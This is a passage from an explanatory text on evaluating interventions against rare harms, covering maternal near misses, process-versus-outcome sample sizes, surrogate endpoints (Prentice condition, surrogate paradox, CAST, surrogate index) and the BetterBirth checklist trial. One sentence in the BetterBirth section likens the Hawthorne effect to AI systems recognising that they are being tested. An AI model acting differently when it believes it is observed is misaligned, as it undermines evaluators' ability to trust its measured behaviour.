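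The criteria for choosing new signal functions in the most recent revision, which ran from 2020 to 2024, were meant to avoid this. *A Delphi process to build consensus on revised Emergency Obstetric and Newborn Care* (Moxon, Wharton-Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes four criteria. A function should be critical to preventing death or disability, frequent enough to reflect how the facility normally works, and simple to define and measure. It should also be a "tracer", meaning that its presence implies other things are in place, as surgery implies anaesthesia. Emergency removal of the uterus, for example, is critical but too rare to show how a facility normally works.

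After 113 experts completed three rounds of surveys, the project expanded the list of functions from nine to 25 and the levels of care from two to three. Only 14 of the 25 functions reached the threshold of 85% agreement on both inclusion and level, and smaller technical groups decided the rest. Moxon and colleagues acknowledge that the longer list may be hard to measure. *Using human-centered design to re-vision the emergency obstetric and newborn care framework* (Moreira, Chodzaza and colleagues, 2025) reports that the revision also added indicators of whether facilities are ready for emergencies and took staff wellbeing into account. Chisanga reports in *Blueprint for Africa* that Zambia is the second country, after Sri Lanka, to use the revised assessment.

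### What near misses add

Indicators of availability and use are poor measures of how well a hospital treats the sickest women. Counting near misses, in which a woman survives a life-threatening condition, can help. In a hypothetical example from *Maternal Near Miss*, a WHO training course (Souza, 2012), an area has 5 deaths and 45 near misses per 1,000 live births. The total of 50 women with life-threatening conditions indicates how much emergency care the area needs. The mortality index is the share of these women who die, here 5 out of 50, or 10%, and a lower index suggests better care.

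If the district had the same proportions, its four deaths would come with 36 near misses, making 40 critically ill women in total. The typical error on a count of 40 is 16%, compared with 50% on a count of four, so the district could monitor how many women become critically ill far more precisely than how many die. The mortality index would gain much less precision because its numerator is still four deaths. Its 95% interval would run from about 3% to 24%.

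A change in near misses alone is also ambiguous. If the hospital began to save two of the four women who would have died, near misses would rise from 36 to 38. But the same rise could mean that more women were becoming critically ill. Evaluators therefore need to look at deaths and near misses together.

Unlike women who die, survivors can describe what happened to them. Souza suggests separating those who were already in a life-threatening condition when they arrived from those who deteriorated in the hospital. A high share of women arriving in that condition points to delays in seeking care or travelling, while deterioration in the hospital may point to delays in treatment. This would help the district decide whether to spend its next budget on the villages or the ward.

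Counting near misses depends on a consistent definition. Hospitals could count every woman with a particular disease, such as eclampsia, but this includes less severe cases. They could count every woman who needs a particular treatment, such as intensive care, but then a hospital that opened more intensive care beds would seem to have more near misses. WHO's criteria rely mainly on signs that an organ is failing, which identify severe cases more reliably. Some of these signs require laboratory tests, so WHO added clinical signs that a hospital without a laboratory can use. Household surveys are less promising because women's accounts agree poorly with medical diagnoses, according to *Measuring Progress in Safe Motherhood Programmes*.

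### Matching the measure to the intervention

The UN indicators are designed for programmes that work through a few well-understood treatments. Lilford and colleagues considered health service reforms more generally, and argued that the best place to measure depends on where in the causal chain the reform acts. They extend Donabedian's chain of structure, process and outcome by dividing process into three parts, which gives four levels at which somebody can intervene:

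- A clinical intervention treats the patient directly, for example with a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke.
- A targeted service intervention improves a particular treatment, for example by setting up a service that gives the drug sooner.
- A generic service intervention affects the organisation as a whole, such as a yearly appraisal for all staff.
- A structural or policy intervention changes what is in place, such as the number of nurses per patient.

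For a clinical intervention, only the patient's outcome lies further along the chain. For the faster stroke service, evaluators can measure either the share of eligible patients who get the drug in time or the share who recover. If research has shown that the drug works, Lilford and colleagues recommend the cheaper study, which is often the one that measures process.

They compare the two in a hypothetical case where half of patients receive the correct treatment and 20% suffer an adverse outcome. Suppose a reform raises correct treatment from 50% to 60%. The number of patients needed in each group, before and after the reform, is approximately

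n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. For the process study this comes to 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24)/0.10², or about 385.

The required size of the outcome study depends on how much of the harm is caused by wrong treatment. In the most favourable case, the adverse outcome happens only when treatment is wrong, as with a reaction to incompatible blood. The half of patients who are treated wrongly then account for the entire overall rate of 20%, so their risk must be 40%. When the reform reduces wrong treatment from 50% to 40% of patients, the overall rate falls to 16%.

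In other cases, wrong treatment only adds to a risk that patients face anyway. Lilford and colleagues give the example of late treatment after a stroke, where patients treated on time still face about three quarters of the risk of those treated late. If half of patients are treated late and the overall rate is 20%, the risk is 17.1% for those treated on time and 22.9% for the rest. Treating another tenth of all patients on time would reduce the overall rate by only 0.57 percentage points.

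| What the study measures | Before | After | Patients in each group | Compared with the process study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment | 50% | 60% | 385 | 1 |
| Adverse outcome, if the failure causes all the risk | 20% | 16% | 1,440 | About 4 times |
| Adverse outcome, if the failure causes a quarter of the risk | 20% | 19.4% | 76,000 | About 200 times |

The sample size formula divides by the square of the difference between the two proportions, as Kalra and Paddock's formula for self-driving cars does, so a small loss of effect along the causal chain greatly increases the sample size needed.

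An adverse outcome that affects one patient in five is also far more common than a maternal death. If the district raised correct treatment of complications from 50% to 60%, it would need about 15 months of patient data from before the change and 15 months from after to detect the improvement. It would need about 87 years of data from each period to detect the resulting fall in deaths, even if incorrect treatment caused every death.

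Process studies cost more per patient. Hospitals routinely record deaths and infections, but to find out whether staff gave the right treatment, someone usually has to read case notes or watch on the ward. Outcomes are therefore the better choice when the expected effect is large and observation is expensive. One well-known study of infections from central venous lines (tubes placed in a large vein) counted bloodstream infections, which fell substantially. A study of tired junior doctors in intensive care instead had observers record their errors.

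### Small effects on many processes

Lilford and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for interventions that act further from the patient. A device that prevents staff from connecting the wrong oxygen pipe affects a single process, whereas a better ratio of nurses to patients might slightly improve hundreds of processes and make a few worse. One estimate they cite is that an intensive care patient undergoes an average of 178 clinical processes a day.

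Detecting a change in any one of these processes would be nearly impossible. If better staffing raised compliance from 50% to 50.5%, a study would need about 157,000 cases in each group to detect the difference. Measuring all the processes would require a great many observers, and combining them into a single score would mean deciding how many missed hand-washings equal one wrong drug. But the processes affect a few shared outcomes, such as mortality, quality of life and patient satisfaction. These outcomes reflect the combined effect of the benefits and the harms, and hospitals already collect some of them.

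Few interventions are purely narrow or purely diffuse. Asthma guidelines might get doctors used to following guidelines and so improve their diabetes care. But rewarding a hospital for investigating suspected cancer quickly might draw attention away from other serious diseases. If such side effects are plausible, Lilford and colleagues advise also measuring the other services that might be affected. The district's programme is also mixed. Stocking blood is narrow enough to judge by transfusions given, but general staff training could affect almost anything the hospital does.

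Even when effects converge, their combined effect may be too small to detect. Lilford and colleagues illustrate this with a clinical computer system that costs £10 million a year in a hospital with 50,000 admissions, or £200 per patient. Suppose it saves two lives per 1,000 patients, and each person saved gains five years of healthy life. The hospital then spends £200,000 per 1,000 patients to gain ten healthy years, or £20,000 for each healthy year. England's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) was then willing to pay £20,000 to £30,000 for a healthy year, so the system would be worth buying.

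Proving that the intervention works is harder. If it lowered mortality from 10% to 9.8%, a simple before-and-after study would need about 700,000 patients, or 14 years of admissions at this hospital. Even then, a mild winter or a change in which patients the hospital admits could easily produce a difference of 0.2 percentage points. A more convincing study with control hospitals would have to be even larger.

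Two lives per 1,000 patients is, if anything, optimistic. A study by Harvard researchers found that deficiencies in care killed one inpatient in 400, or 2.5 per 1,000, so the computer would have to prevent 80% of these deaths to save two lives. If it prevented half of them, which Lilford and colleagues call ambitious, it would save 1.25 lives per 1,000. Each healthy year would then cost £32,000, slightly too much for NICE, and a study would need about 1.8 million patients to detect the effect. The hospital therefore can't easily determine whether the computer is worth buying by counting deaths.

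### When neither level can be measured

In such cases Lilford and colleagues recommend starting with a simple model of costs and benefits, which is sometimes enough to settle the question. For example, one model assessed a proposal to close hospital wards in rotation for deep cleaning. It combined data on how quickly bacteria return to cleaned surfaces with expert opinion about the likely effect on infections. Even by the most optimistic expert's estimate, the benefit did not justify the cost of closing the wards, so there was little reason to run a trial.

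If a study might be feasible, value-of-information analysis can help decide whether it is worth its cost. The analysis treats information as valuable only if it could change a decision. Suppose the hospital values a healthy year at £30,000. If the computer system saves two lives per 1,000 patients, its benefits are worth £15 million a year, £5 million more than it costs. If it saves nobody, the hospital loses £10 million a year. A manager who is 75% confident that the system works should buy it, because the expected gain is 0.75 × £5 million − 0.25 × £10 million, or £1.25 million a year.

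A perfect study would be useful only if the system does not work, which has a 25% chance, and it would then save the hospital from wasting £10 million a year. The study is therefore worth 0.25 × £10 million, or £2.5 million, for each year the decision affects. If the manager were 95% confident that the system works, it would be worth only £0.5 million a year. Real studies are imperfect and worth less. Analysts calculate the value of studies of different sizes, subtract what each would cost, and choose the size with the greatest net value. The result also depends on how many hospitals face the same decision, so a study that is far too expensive for one hospital might be well worth funding for a national health service.

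The remaining option is to look for evidence further up the chain. Evaluators can check whether staff use the intervention as intended, whether it changes things like morale and knowledge, how it performed in tests before its introduction, and what happened when others tried something similar. Lilford and colleagues imagine an online course that teaches all clinical staff about patient safety. A measurable fall in errors or deaths would be too much to expect. But if staff attend the course, like it and then score better on a reliable questionnaire about safety culture, that may justify continuing it.

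This is a fairly low standard, because many people enjoy a course and then work exactly as before. Lilford and colleagues also concede that published research linking culture to patient outcomes is likely to be distorted, because studies that find a link are more likely to be published. This kind of evidence seems adequate support for a cheap course that is unlikely to do harm, but weak support for spending £10 million a year.

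### What a null result means

Lilford and colleagues would record deaths even in a study too small to detect a change in them. The effect may be larger than expected, and later reviewers can combine the data with those from other studies. However, readers may mistake a non-significant result for proof that the intervention failed.

Suppose the hospital compares deaths among 50,000 patients in the year before it installs the computer system with deaths among 50,000 in the year after. If the system saves two lives per 1,000 patients, the study has only about 18% power, so it would find no significant difference about 82% of the time. If the system were useless, the study would find no significant difference 95% of the time. These probabilities are so similar that a null result hardly distinguishes a useful system from a useless one. A manager who was 75% confident in the system beforehand should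 still be about 72% confident after a null result.

With the 700,000 patients that the calculation called for, the power would be 80%, and a null result would lower the same manager's confidence from 75% to about 39%. Both studies' null results would be reported as "not significant", but their confidence intervals would show the difference between them. If the small study found the same death rate in both years, its 95% interval would run from 3.7 lives saved per 1,000 patients to 3.7 lives lost, so the system could be well worth buying or could be killing people.

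## When an intermediate indicator can stand in for the harm

When Lilford and colleagues recommend counting correct treatments instead of deaths, they assume that earlier research has shown how much the treatment reduces deaths. Often the only evidence is that people with better values on some indicator tend to have better outcomes. An evaluator who uses such an indicator as a surrogate is betting that an intervention that improves it will also reduce the harm.

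An indicator can correlate strongly with the harm and still be a poor substitute for it. When patients with breast cancer take drugs before surgery, sometimes no tumour remains by the time of the operation, which oncologists call a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients. Those with a complete response relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). But a treatment's effect on complete responses barely predicted its effect on relapse and death, explaining only 3% of the variation between trials (R² = 0.03, 95% interval 0 to 0.25).

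The hazard ratio compares patients with one another, so it helps a doctor judge a patient's prospects. An evaluator needs to compare trials instead, to learn what happens to the harm when an intervention changes the indicator. For some surrogates, an intervention's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the harm well. In eight trials of drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer, given after surgery to 21,480 patients, effects on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival. Using this surrogate saves a lot of time, because a fifth of these patients relapse or die within about six years, whereas it takes about 13 years for a fifth of them to die.

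### The Prentice condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that a valid surrogate should meet. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write it as

Y ⊥ W | S, X

Here Y is the final outcome, W is whether a person received the intervention, S is the surrogate and X is a set of background traits, such as age, that the intervention cannot affect. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given". Among people with the same surrogate value and traits, those who received the intervention must suffer the harm exactly as often as those who did not. If so, S captures the intervention's whole effect on Y.

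The condition can fail because the intervention affects the harm by a route that bypasses the indicator. For example, a cancer drug might shrink tumours but have lethal side effects. An evaluator who measured only the tumours would miss those deaths.

An indicator can also fail as a stand-in for the outcome because the two have a common cause. The economist David McKenzie gives an example about wage subsidies for young women in Jordan in the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*. Suppose that 30% of the women would always work, 20% would work only while they had the subsidy, and 50% would never work. Without a subsidy, the women working at 23 are the same ones who work at 30, so early employment looks like a perfect surrogate. The subsidy raises employment at 23 from 30% to 50%, and an evaluator would predict the same rise at 30, but there would be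 none because the extra women stop working when the subsidy ends. Prentice's condition fails because, of the women working at 23, all of those without the subsidy still work at 30, but only 60% of those who had it do.

Even if the condition holds, the relation between indicator and outcome may change from one setting to another. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease gets worse was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. Doctors then had few drugs to offer patients whose disease had progressed. In a later analysis of 22 trials, R² was only 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that a surrogate can weaken as the number of effective treatments available after progression grows.

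People can also break the relation between an indicator and the harm by trying to change the indicator directly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, who often have to predict long-run results from short experiments. One participant described a company that learns that users active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. More users will return on day 7, but the company can no longer use the old correlation to predict how many will be active on day 60.

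Researchers can test Prentice's condition in a trial that records both the surrogate and the final outcome. They check whether the intervention still predicts the outcome after adjusting for the surrogate, and usually accept the surrogate if it does not. But a trial with few deaths would probably miss any remaining effect, so a surrogate is more likely to pass this test when the data are poor. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

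### The surrogate paradox

An indicator can improve, and predict less harm in every group, while the intervention increases the harm. Suppose a hospital sets a target of treating emergency patients within 30 minutes. The share of patients who get prompt treatment, S, rises from 0.40 to 0.64. To meet the target, however, managers move nurses from the recovery ward, which puts every patient at greater risk after treatment. Let W be 1 under the target and 0 before it, and suppose that

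deaths per 1,000 patients = 10 − 4S + 3W

| Deaths per 1,000 patients | Late treatment | Prompt treatment | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the target (40% prompt) | 10 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Under the target (64% prompt) | 13 | 9 | 10.4 |

Prompt treatment prevents four deaths per 1,000 patients who receive it in both periods. Because another 24% of patients now get it, the target prevents 0.24 × 4, or about one death per 1,000 patients. But the shortage of nurses causes three deaths per 1,000, so total deaths rise by about two per 1,000. An evaluator who recorded only treatment times would conclude that the target had reduced deaths.

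The evaluator would also be able to detect the improvement in prompt treatment long before the rise in deaths. The formula that Lilford and colleagues use gives a required sample of about 64 patients from each period for the improvement and about 35,000 from each for the rise in deaths.

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this phenomenon the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. They showed that it can occur even with surrogates that meet several of the formal definitions statisticians had proposed. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out. Adapted to a harm, they are:

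- Within each group, people with a better value of the surrogate suffer no more harm.
- The intervention shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate in the good direction, or at least does not worsen it.
- Among people with the same value of the surrogate, those who received the intervention suffer no more harm than those who did not.

The hospital's target meets the first two conditions but not the last, because among patients who get prompt treatment, 9 per 1,000 die under the target and 6 per 1,000 die without it. The evaluator can check the second condition with data on treatment times alone, but checking the last requires counting deaths under the target, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

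Without that count, the evaluator has to rely on judgement. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises three questions to guide it, which VanderWeele (2013) proposed in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*. The first is whether the intervention might do harm by another route. At the hospital, considering this might have led someone to ask where the extra nurses were coming from. The second is whether a common cause might explain why the surrogate predicts the outcome. The third is whether the intervention might improve the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it. If the answer to all three is "probably not", the surrogate is less likely to mislead.

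Most participants in the platforms' workshop thought that the short-run and long-run effects of a change rarely have opposite signs. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions often involve content quality. Facebook ranked the feeds of a random group of users without some of the signals that demote clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active.

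This is only weak reassurance for rare harms, because the platforms' best surrogate is often an early measurement of the outcome itself, such as this week's activity used to predict activity in six months. For a rare harm, the equivalent would be a count of deaths early in the study, which has the same problem of small numbers.

### Drugs that suppressed the warning sign

The best-known medical example is the use of drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Survivors who have frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. According to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, one drug was approved because it suppressed these beats, before trials showed its effect on deaths.

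The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) counted deaths. The researchers first gave each patient up to three drugs to find one that reduced their extra heartbeats. They found one for 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%) and randomly assigned only these patients to continue the drug or take a placebo. The surrogate had therefore already improved in everyone who entered the comparison.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients taking them, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking the placebo (3.0%). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo.

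There are at least two possible reasons why the surrogate misled doctors. The extra beats may have been mainly a sign of a badly damaged heart, so suppressing them would not help. Or suppressing them may have helped a little while the drugs did greater harm in some other way. Even if the first explanation is right, the drugs must also have done some harm that a count of extra beats did not capture, because a useless treatment would have left the death rate unchanged.

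CAST could detect this harm with fewer than 1,500 patients because death was fairly common among them. Suppose the risk on the placebo had been 2 in 1,000, as in the district's maternity programme, and the drugs had still multiplied it by 2.5. The researchers would have expected one or two deaths on the placebo and three or four on the drugs, and they could easily have attributed the difference to chance.

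### The surrogate index

A single indicator rarely captures everything an intervention does. Athey and colleagues therefore combine several into a "surrogate index", which is a prediction of the final outcome. Their method uses two datasets. One is an experiment that records the intervention, the surrogates and background traits, but not the final outcome. The other, which can be ordinary records, links the surrogates and traits to the final outcome but need not include the intervention. The method has three steps:

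1. In the linking dataset, estimate μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], the average final outcome among people with surrogate values s and traits x. This could be a simple regression or a machine-learning model.
2. In the experiment, use μ to predict the final outcome of each participant.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average prediction in the intervention group. If the assignment was random, the difference is the estimated effect on the final outcome.

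In a simple linear model, this means multiplying the intervention's effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's coefficient and adding the results. The hospital with the 30-minute target has one surrogate, with a coefficient of −4. The target raised the surrogate by 0.24, so the index predicts 0.96 fewer deaths per 1,000.

Using several surrogates can make the Prentice condition more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. Clickbait would attract clicks without selling anything, but would probably score worse if the advertiser also measured time spent on the website. For the same reason, the hospital would do better to record staffing on the recovery ward as well as treatment times.

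The method depends on three assumptions. The first, unconfoundedness, is that the two groups in the experiment do not differ systematically before the intervention, which random assignment ensures. The second, surrogacy, is the Prentice condition. The third, comparability, is that people with the same surrogate values and traits have the same distribution of final outcomes in both datasets. The linking dataset must also include people like those in the experiment. Neither surrogacy nor comparability can be tested with these two datasets, because no one in them has a record of both the intervention and the final outcome.

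The linear case shows how large the error is when these assumptions fail. Suppose that in the experiment the final outcome is really a + bS + dW, where d is the effect that bypasses the surrogate, and that in the linking dataset the coefficient on S is b′ instead of b. If the intervention changes the average surrogate by ΔS, the true effect is bΔS + d, but the index gives b′ΔS. The error is therefore

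true effect − estimate = d + (b − b′)ΔS

For the hospital, d is 3 and the coefficients are equal, so the index misses three deaths per 1,000. If prompt treatment prevented only two deaths per 1,000 at this hospital, instead of the four in the linking dataset, the index would miss another 0.48 per 1,000. Athey and colleagues derive more general formulas with the same two sources of error. A change in the relation between surrogate and outcome adds little error if the intervention barely changes the surrogate, but an effect that bypasses the surrogate can be any size.

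Bias can also come from an unmeasured variable that affects both the surrogate and the outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction that uses measured variables as proxies for the unmeasured one, but an evaluator must first find suitable proxies.

### How well the index has performed

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, which a randomised trial had followed for nine years. In Riverside, the programme raised the average employment rate over the 36 quarters by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2). The researchers then set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to recover this effect using employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters as surrogates. They used data on 13,725 people at three other sites to link these surrogates to long-term employment.

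With one quarter of data, the index predicted an effect of only 1.1 points. With six quarters, it predicted 6.1 points, close to the true effect, which took another seven and a half years to observe. Assuming that the average effect over the first six quarters would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points, nearly twice the true effect, because the programme's benefits faded.

The index was also more precise than the direct measurement, since a prediction leaves out the random events in people's lives that the surrogates cannot explain. The paper's abstract reports a 35% reduction in standard errors, although the reduction for employment was about half (0.6 points against 1.2). This precision can be deceptive because, as Sigerson and colleagues warn, confidence intervals from a surrogate index do not include the possible bias from failed assumptions.

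Because the trial had recorded the long-term outcomes, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. Using six quarters of data on the surrogates, they found no significant sign of an effect that bypassed them. The comparability assumption failed, because employment in Riverside was about one point lower than among similar people elsewhere. But a constant gap affects both groups' predictions equally, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, which may be why the estimate was still accurate. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data were consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

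This was a favourable test because the final outcome, average employment over nine years, includes the six quarters that served as surrogates. Employment is also common, so the linking dataset contained thousands of relevant outcomes.

In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) ran a broader test on nine randomised trials in development economics, using a version of the method that had circulated since 2019. The trials followed people for 5 to 20 years and included cash transfers in Colombia, deworming in Kenya and psychotherapy in Pakistan. For each trial, the researchers hid the long-term outcomes, predicted them from earlier surveys and compared the estimated effect with the real one. They used the trial's own control group as the linking dataset, which made comparability as plausible as possible.

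The index underestimated the effects by an average of 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations, depending on the prediction method. This is about half the average true effect of 0.105. Its standard errors were 52% as large as those of the direct estimates. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the result as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That seems too strong a claim for any single estimate, because the bias varied a lot. If the bias followed a bell curve with the spread they report, nearly three in ten estimates would be too high.

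One likely reason for the underestimates is that the surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped people. For example, deworming might raise a child's later income through social skills as well as schooling, but a survey might record only the schooling. Bernard and colleagues also blame the prediction models, whose predictions varied much less than the real outcomes. This explanation is less convincing, since even an unbiased prediction varies less than the outcome it predicts. Ordinary linear regression, which does not shrink its coefficients, also produced about the same bias as the more elaborate methods.

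The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92, but it had no clear relationship with the bias in the estimates. A model can predict income very well from things the programme does not change, such as family background, and still be no use for estimating the programme's effect. Simple programmes had a smaller average error than complex ones (0.059 against 0.107 standard deviations), as one would expect if they work through fewer routes, but with only 16 treatments this is weak evidence.

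Both studies could measure the error only because they had long-term results. The experts at the platforms' workshop agreed that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long experiments, and that an index that works for one kind of change may mislead for another. Such experiments exist for some harms. For example, trials of a childbirth checklist and of water treatment have recorded deaths as well as intermediate indicators.

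### When the harm is rare or has never happened

Athey and colleagues note that surrogates improve precision most when the final outcome is rare or noisy. They would suit rare harms well, provided the dataset linking the surrogate to the harm contains enough cases of the harm to show how the two are related.

Suppose the hospital did not know that prompt treatment prevents four deaths per 1,000 and had to estimate this from old records. To get a 95% interval from about two to six, it would need records of about 32,000 patients, including about 270 deaths. That is still far fewer patients than the roughly 134,000 in each group that a study would need to detect a fall of 0.96 deaths per 1,000 directly. The hospital could also use other hospitals' records and reuse the result for its next reform. But if deaths were 100 times rarer, it would still need about 270 of them, and so records of about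 3.2 million patients.

Surrogates are even harder to validate when an intervention works well. Vaccine researchers would like to use antibodies in the blood as a surrogate for protection, but an excellent vaccine leaves very few infections among the vaccinated to show how well antibodies predict infection. Callegaro and Tibaldi (2019), in *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials*, simulated trials with 25 subgroups of 40 people, in which the vaccine's effect on antibodies explained 90% of the variation in protection between subgroups. The standard method estimated this share at 59% on average when the vaccine was 75% effective, and at 46% when it was 90% effective. This made a good surrogate look poor, largely because many subgroups had no infections among the vaccinated. A statistical correction raised both estimates to about 72%, still well below the true share of 90%.

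If the harm has never happened, no linking dataset exists. Every recorded outcome is zero, so a model fitted to the records would predict zero harm at every value of the indicator. The surrogate index would then give an effect of zero for any intervention, however effective. Analysts can still use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the overall rate of harm, but not to find out whether that rate depends on the indicator. They can study a milder harm that does occur, though the relation between mild and severe harms can change, as it did in the crash data. Otherwise they have to replace the missing data with a model built on assumptions and expert judgement, as they do for catastrophic misuse of AI.

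## Trials in which the indicator and the deaths disagreed

Researchers sometimes record deaths as well as an intermediate indicator, so they can check whether the indicator would have led to the right conclusion. Two large bodies of evidence suggest that an indicator can overstate or understate the effect on deaths. In northern India, coaches persuaded maternity staff to follow recommended practices far more often, but about as many babies died as in facilities without coaches. In trials of water treatment, deaths of young children seem to have fallen by much more than one would expect from the reduction in diarrhoea.

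### The BetterBirth trial

WHO's Safe Childbirth Checklist reminds birth attendants of 28 practices, such as washing their hands and taking the mother's blood pressure, at four moments between admission and discharge. Small studies had found that staff who used it gave better care. The BetterBirth trial, published in 2017, tested whether it would also save lives in Uttar Pradesh, India.

The researchers matched 120 government health facilities into 60 pairs by type, size, staffing and distance from a hospital. In each pair, they randomly chose one facility to receive the programme. Nurses trained as coaches made about 42 day-long visits to each of these facilities over eight months, twice a week at first and monthly by the end. They encouraged staff to use the checklist and helped them solve problems, but the programme provided no clinical training, money or supplies apart from copies of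 the checklist.

The main outcome was a composite of several harms. It counted a birth if the baby was stillborn, if the baby or mother died within seven days, or if the mother had a severe complication, such as a haemorrhage or a seizure. A composite includes more events than any of its parts, which increases statistical power, but the result mostly reflects the most common part. In the control facilities, about 12% of women reported a severe complication, while about 5% of births ended in a death. The researchers therefore also compared deaths alone. They learned the outcome for 157,145 of the 157,689 women in the trial.

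To measure practice, other nurses watched 4,888 births at 15 of the pairs and recorded 18 of the practices.

| | Coached facilities | Control facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 18 practices carried out, after 2 months | 72.8% | 41.7% |
| The same, after 12 months | 61.7% | 43.9% |
| Oxytocin within a minute of birth, after 2 months | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| Hand hygiene just before delivery, after 2 months | 35.3% | 0.6% |
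| Composite outcome | 15.1% | 15.3% |
| Stillbirth or newborn death | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Deaths of mothers | 78 of 79,797 | 71 of 77,346 |

The trial found no clear effect on the composite outcome (relative risk 0.99, 95% interval 0.83 to 1.18) or on stillbirth or newborn death (1.03, 0.89 to 1.20), although an evaluator who had measured only practice would have reported a clear success.

These intervals are wide for a trial with 7,445 deaths of babies. Rates of harm differed as much as tenfold between facilities, so births in the same facility were far from independent, and the deaths carried only about as much information as 700 independent ones. The researchers later calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a 9% reduction in the composite, but the interval they report implies that the reduction would have had to be about 22% to give them that chance. The result makes a large benefit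 unlikely, but the interval for deaths of babies still allows a worthwhile reduction of 11%, or about five deaths per 1,000 births.

### Why better practice did not reduce deaths

One possible reason is that staff followed the practices mainly when somebody was watching. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect, and a similar problem arises when AI systems recognise that they are being tested. The observers never visited when the coaches were there, so the coaches' presence cannot have raised the recorded figures, but the observers' own presence may have. They watched the control facilities too, but staff there had not spent months learning the practices. The observers also saw only 3% of births, all in the daytime. At the other births, the gain may have been much less than the 31 points they recorded.

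The decline in staff's use of the recommended practices after the coaching ended is a weaker explanation. Four months later, they gave oxytocin promptly at 54% of births, down from 80%, and used the checklist at 17% of admissions, down from 57%. If this decline had been the main problem, deaths should have fallen while the coaches were still visiting twice a week. The researchers analysed each phase of the programme separately and found no significant difference in any of them.

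What the score included seems more important. Six of the 18 items recorded only whether supplies, such as a clean towel or a cord tie, were within reach at the bedside, so they were structure measures. About half of the score's rise came from clean towels and pads and from taking temperatures and blood pressure. None of these saves a life by itself. A high blood pressure reading helps only if someone treats the woman, and the programme hardly changed emergency treatment. Staff gave magnesium sulphate, which treats the seizures of eclampsia, to 1 of 1,259 observed women in the coached facilities and 3 of 1,304 in the others. Rates of caesareans and blood transfusions were almost identical in the two groups, and supplies were no better in the coached facilities.

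The oxytocin result is harder to explain this way because the drug acts directly to prevent haemorrhage. Its prompt use almost quadrupled under observation, but 7.2% of women in the coached facilities reported a haemorrhage, compared with 7.6% in the control facilities (relative risk 0.95, interval 0.77 to 1.17). Fewer women may have received oxytocin when nobody was watching, or the women's own reports of haemorrhage may have been too inaccurate to show the benefit.

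The researchers firmly rejected the conclusion that the practices are not worth improving, since each is supported by its own evidence. They suggested that adherence was still too low, with staff cleaning their hands properly at only about a third of births, and that gaps in skills, supplies and management remained. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also points to a flaw in the score. A score that weights every practice equally can rise a lot while the few actions that prevent most deaths barely change. The 31-point gain therefore overstated the benefit, even if every practice on the list is worthwhile.

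### Pooling the checklist trials

*The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices* (Kaplan, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) pools BetterBirth with two smaller randomised trials, in Indonesia and Pakistan. More than nine in ten of the 169,511 births come from BetterBirth, so the pooled result is hardly an independent check on that trial. Staff in the checklist facilities carried out a larger share of 15 recommended practices than staff in the control facilities, by 24 percentage points (interval 22 to 27). In the full sample, the checklist group had 1.8 fewer stillbirths per 1,000 births (interval 5.2 fewer to 1.6 more), and no measure of deaths differed significantly between the groups.

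In the facilities and months in which observers were recording practice, however, the checklist facilities had 9.8 fewer stillbirths per 1,000 births (interval 1.1 to 18.5 fewer, p = 0.03).

This is an intention-to-treat estimate, which compares facilities according to their random assignment, whether or not their staff ever picked up the checklist. It answers the question that a health ministry would ask, which is what happens if it introduces the programme. Kaplan and colleagues also give a complier estimate, the effect on births at which staff used the checklist because of the programme. In its simplest form,

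complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / difference in use between the groups

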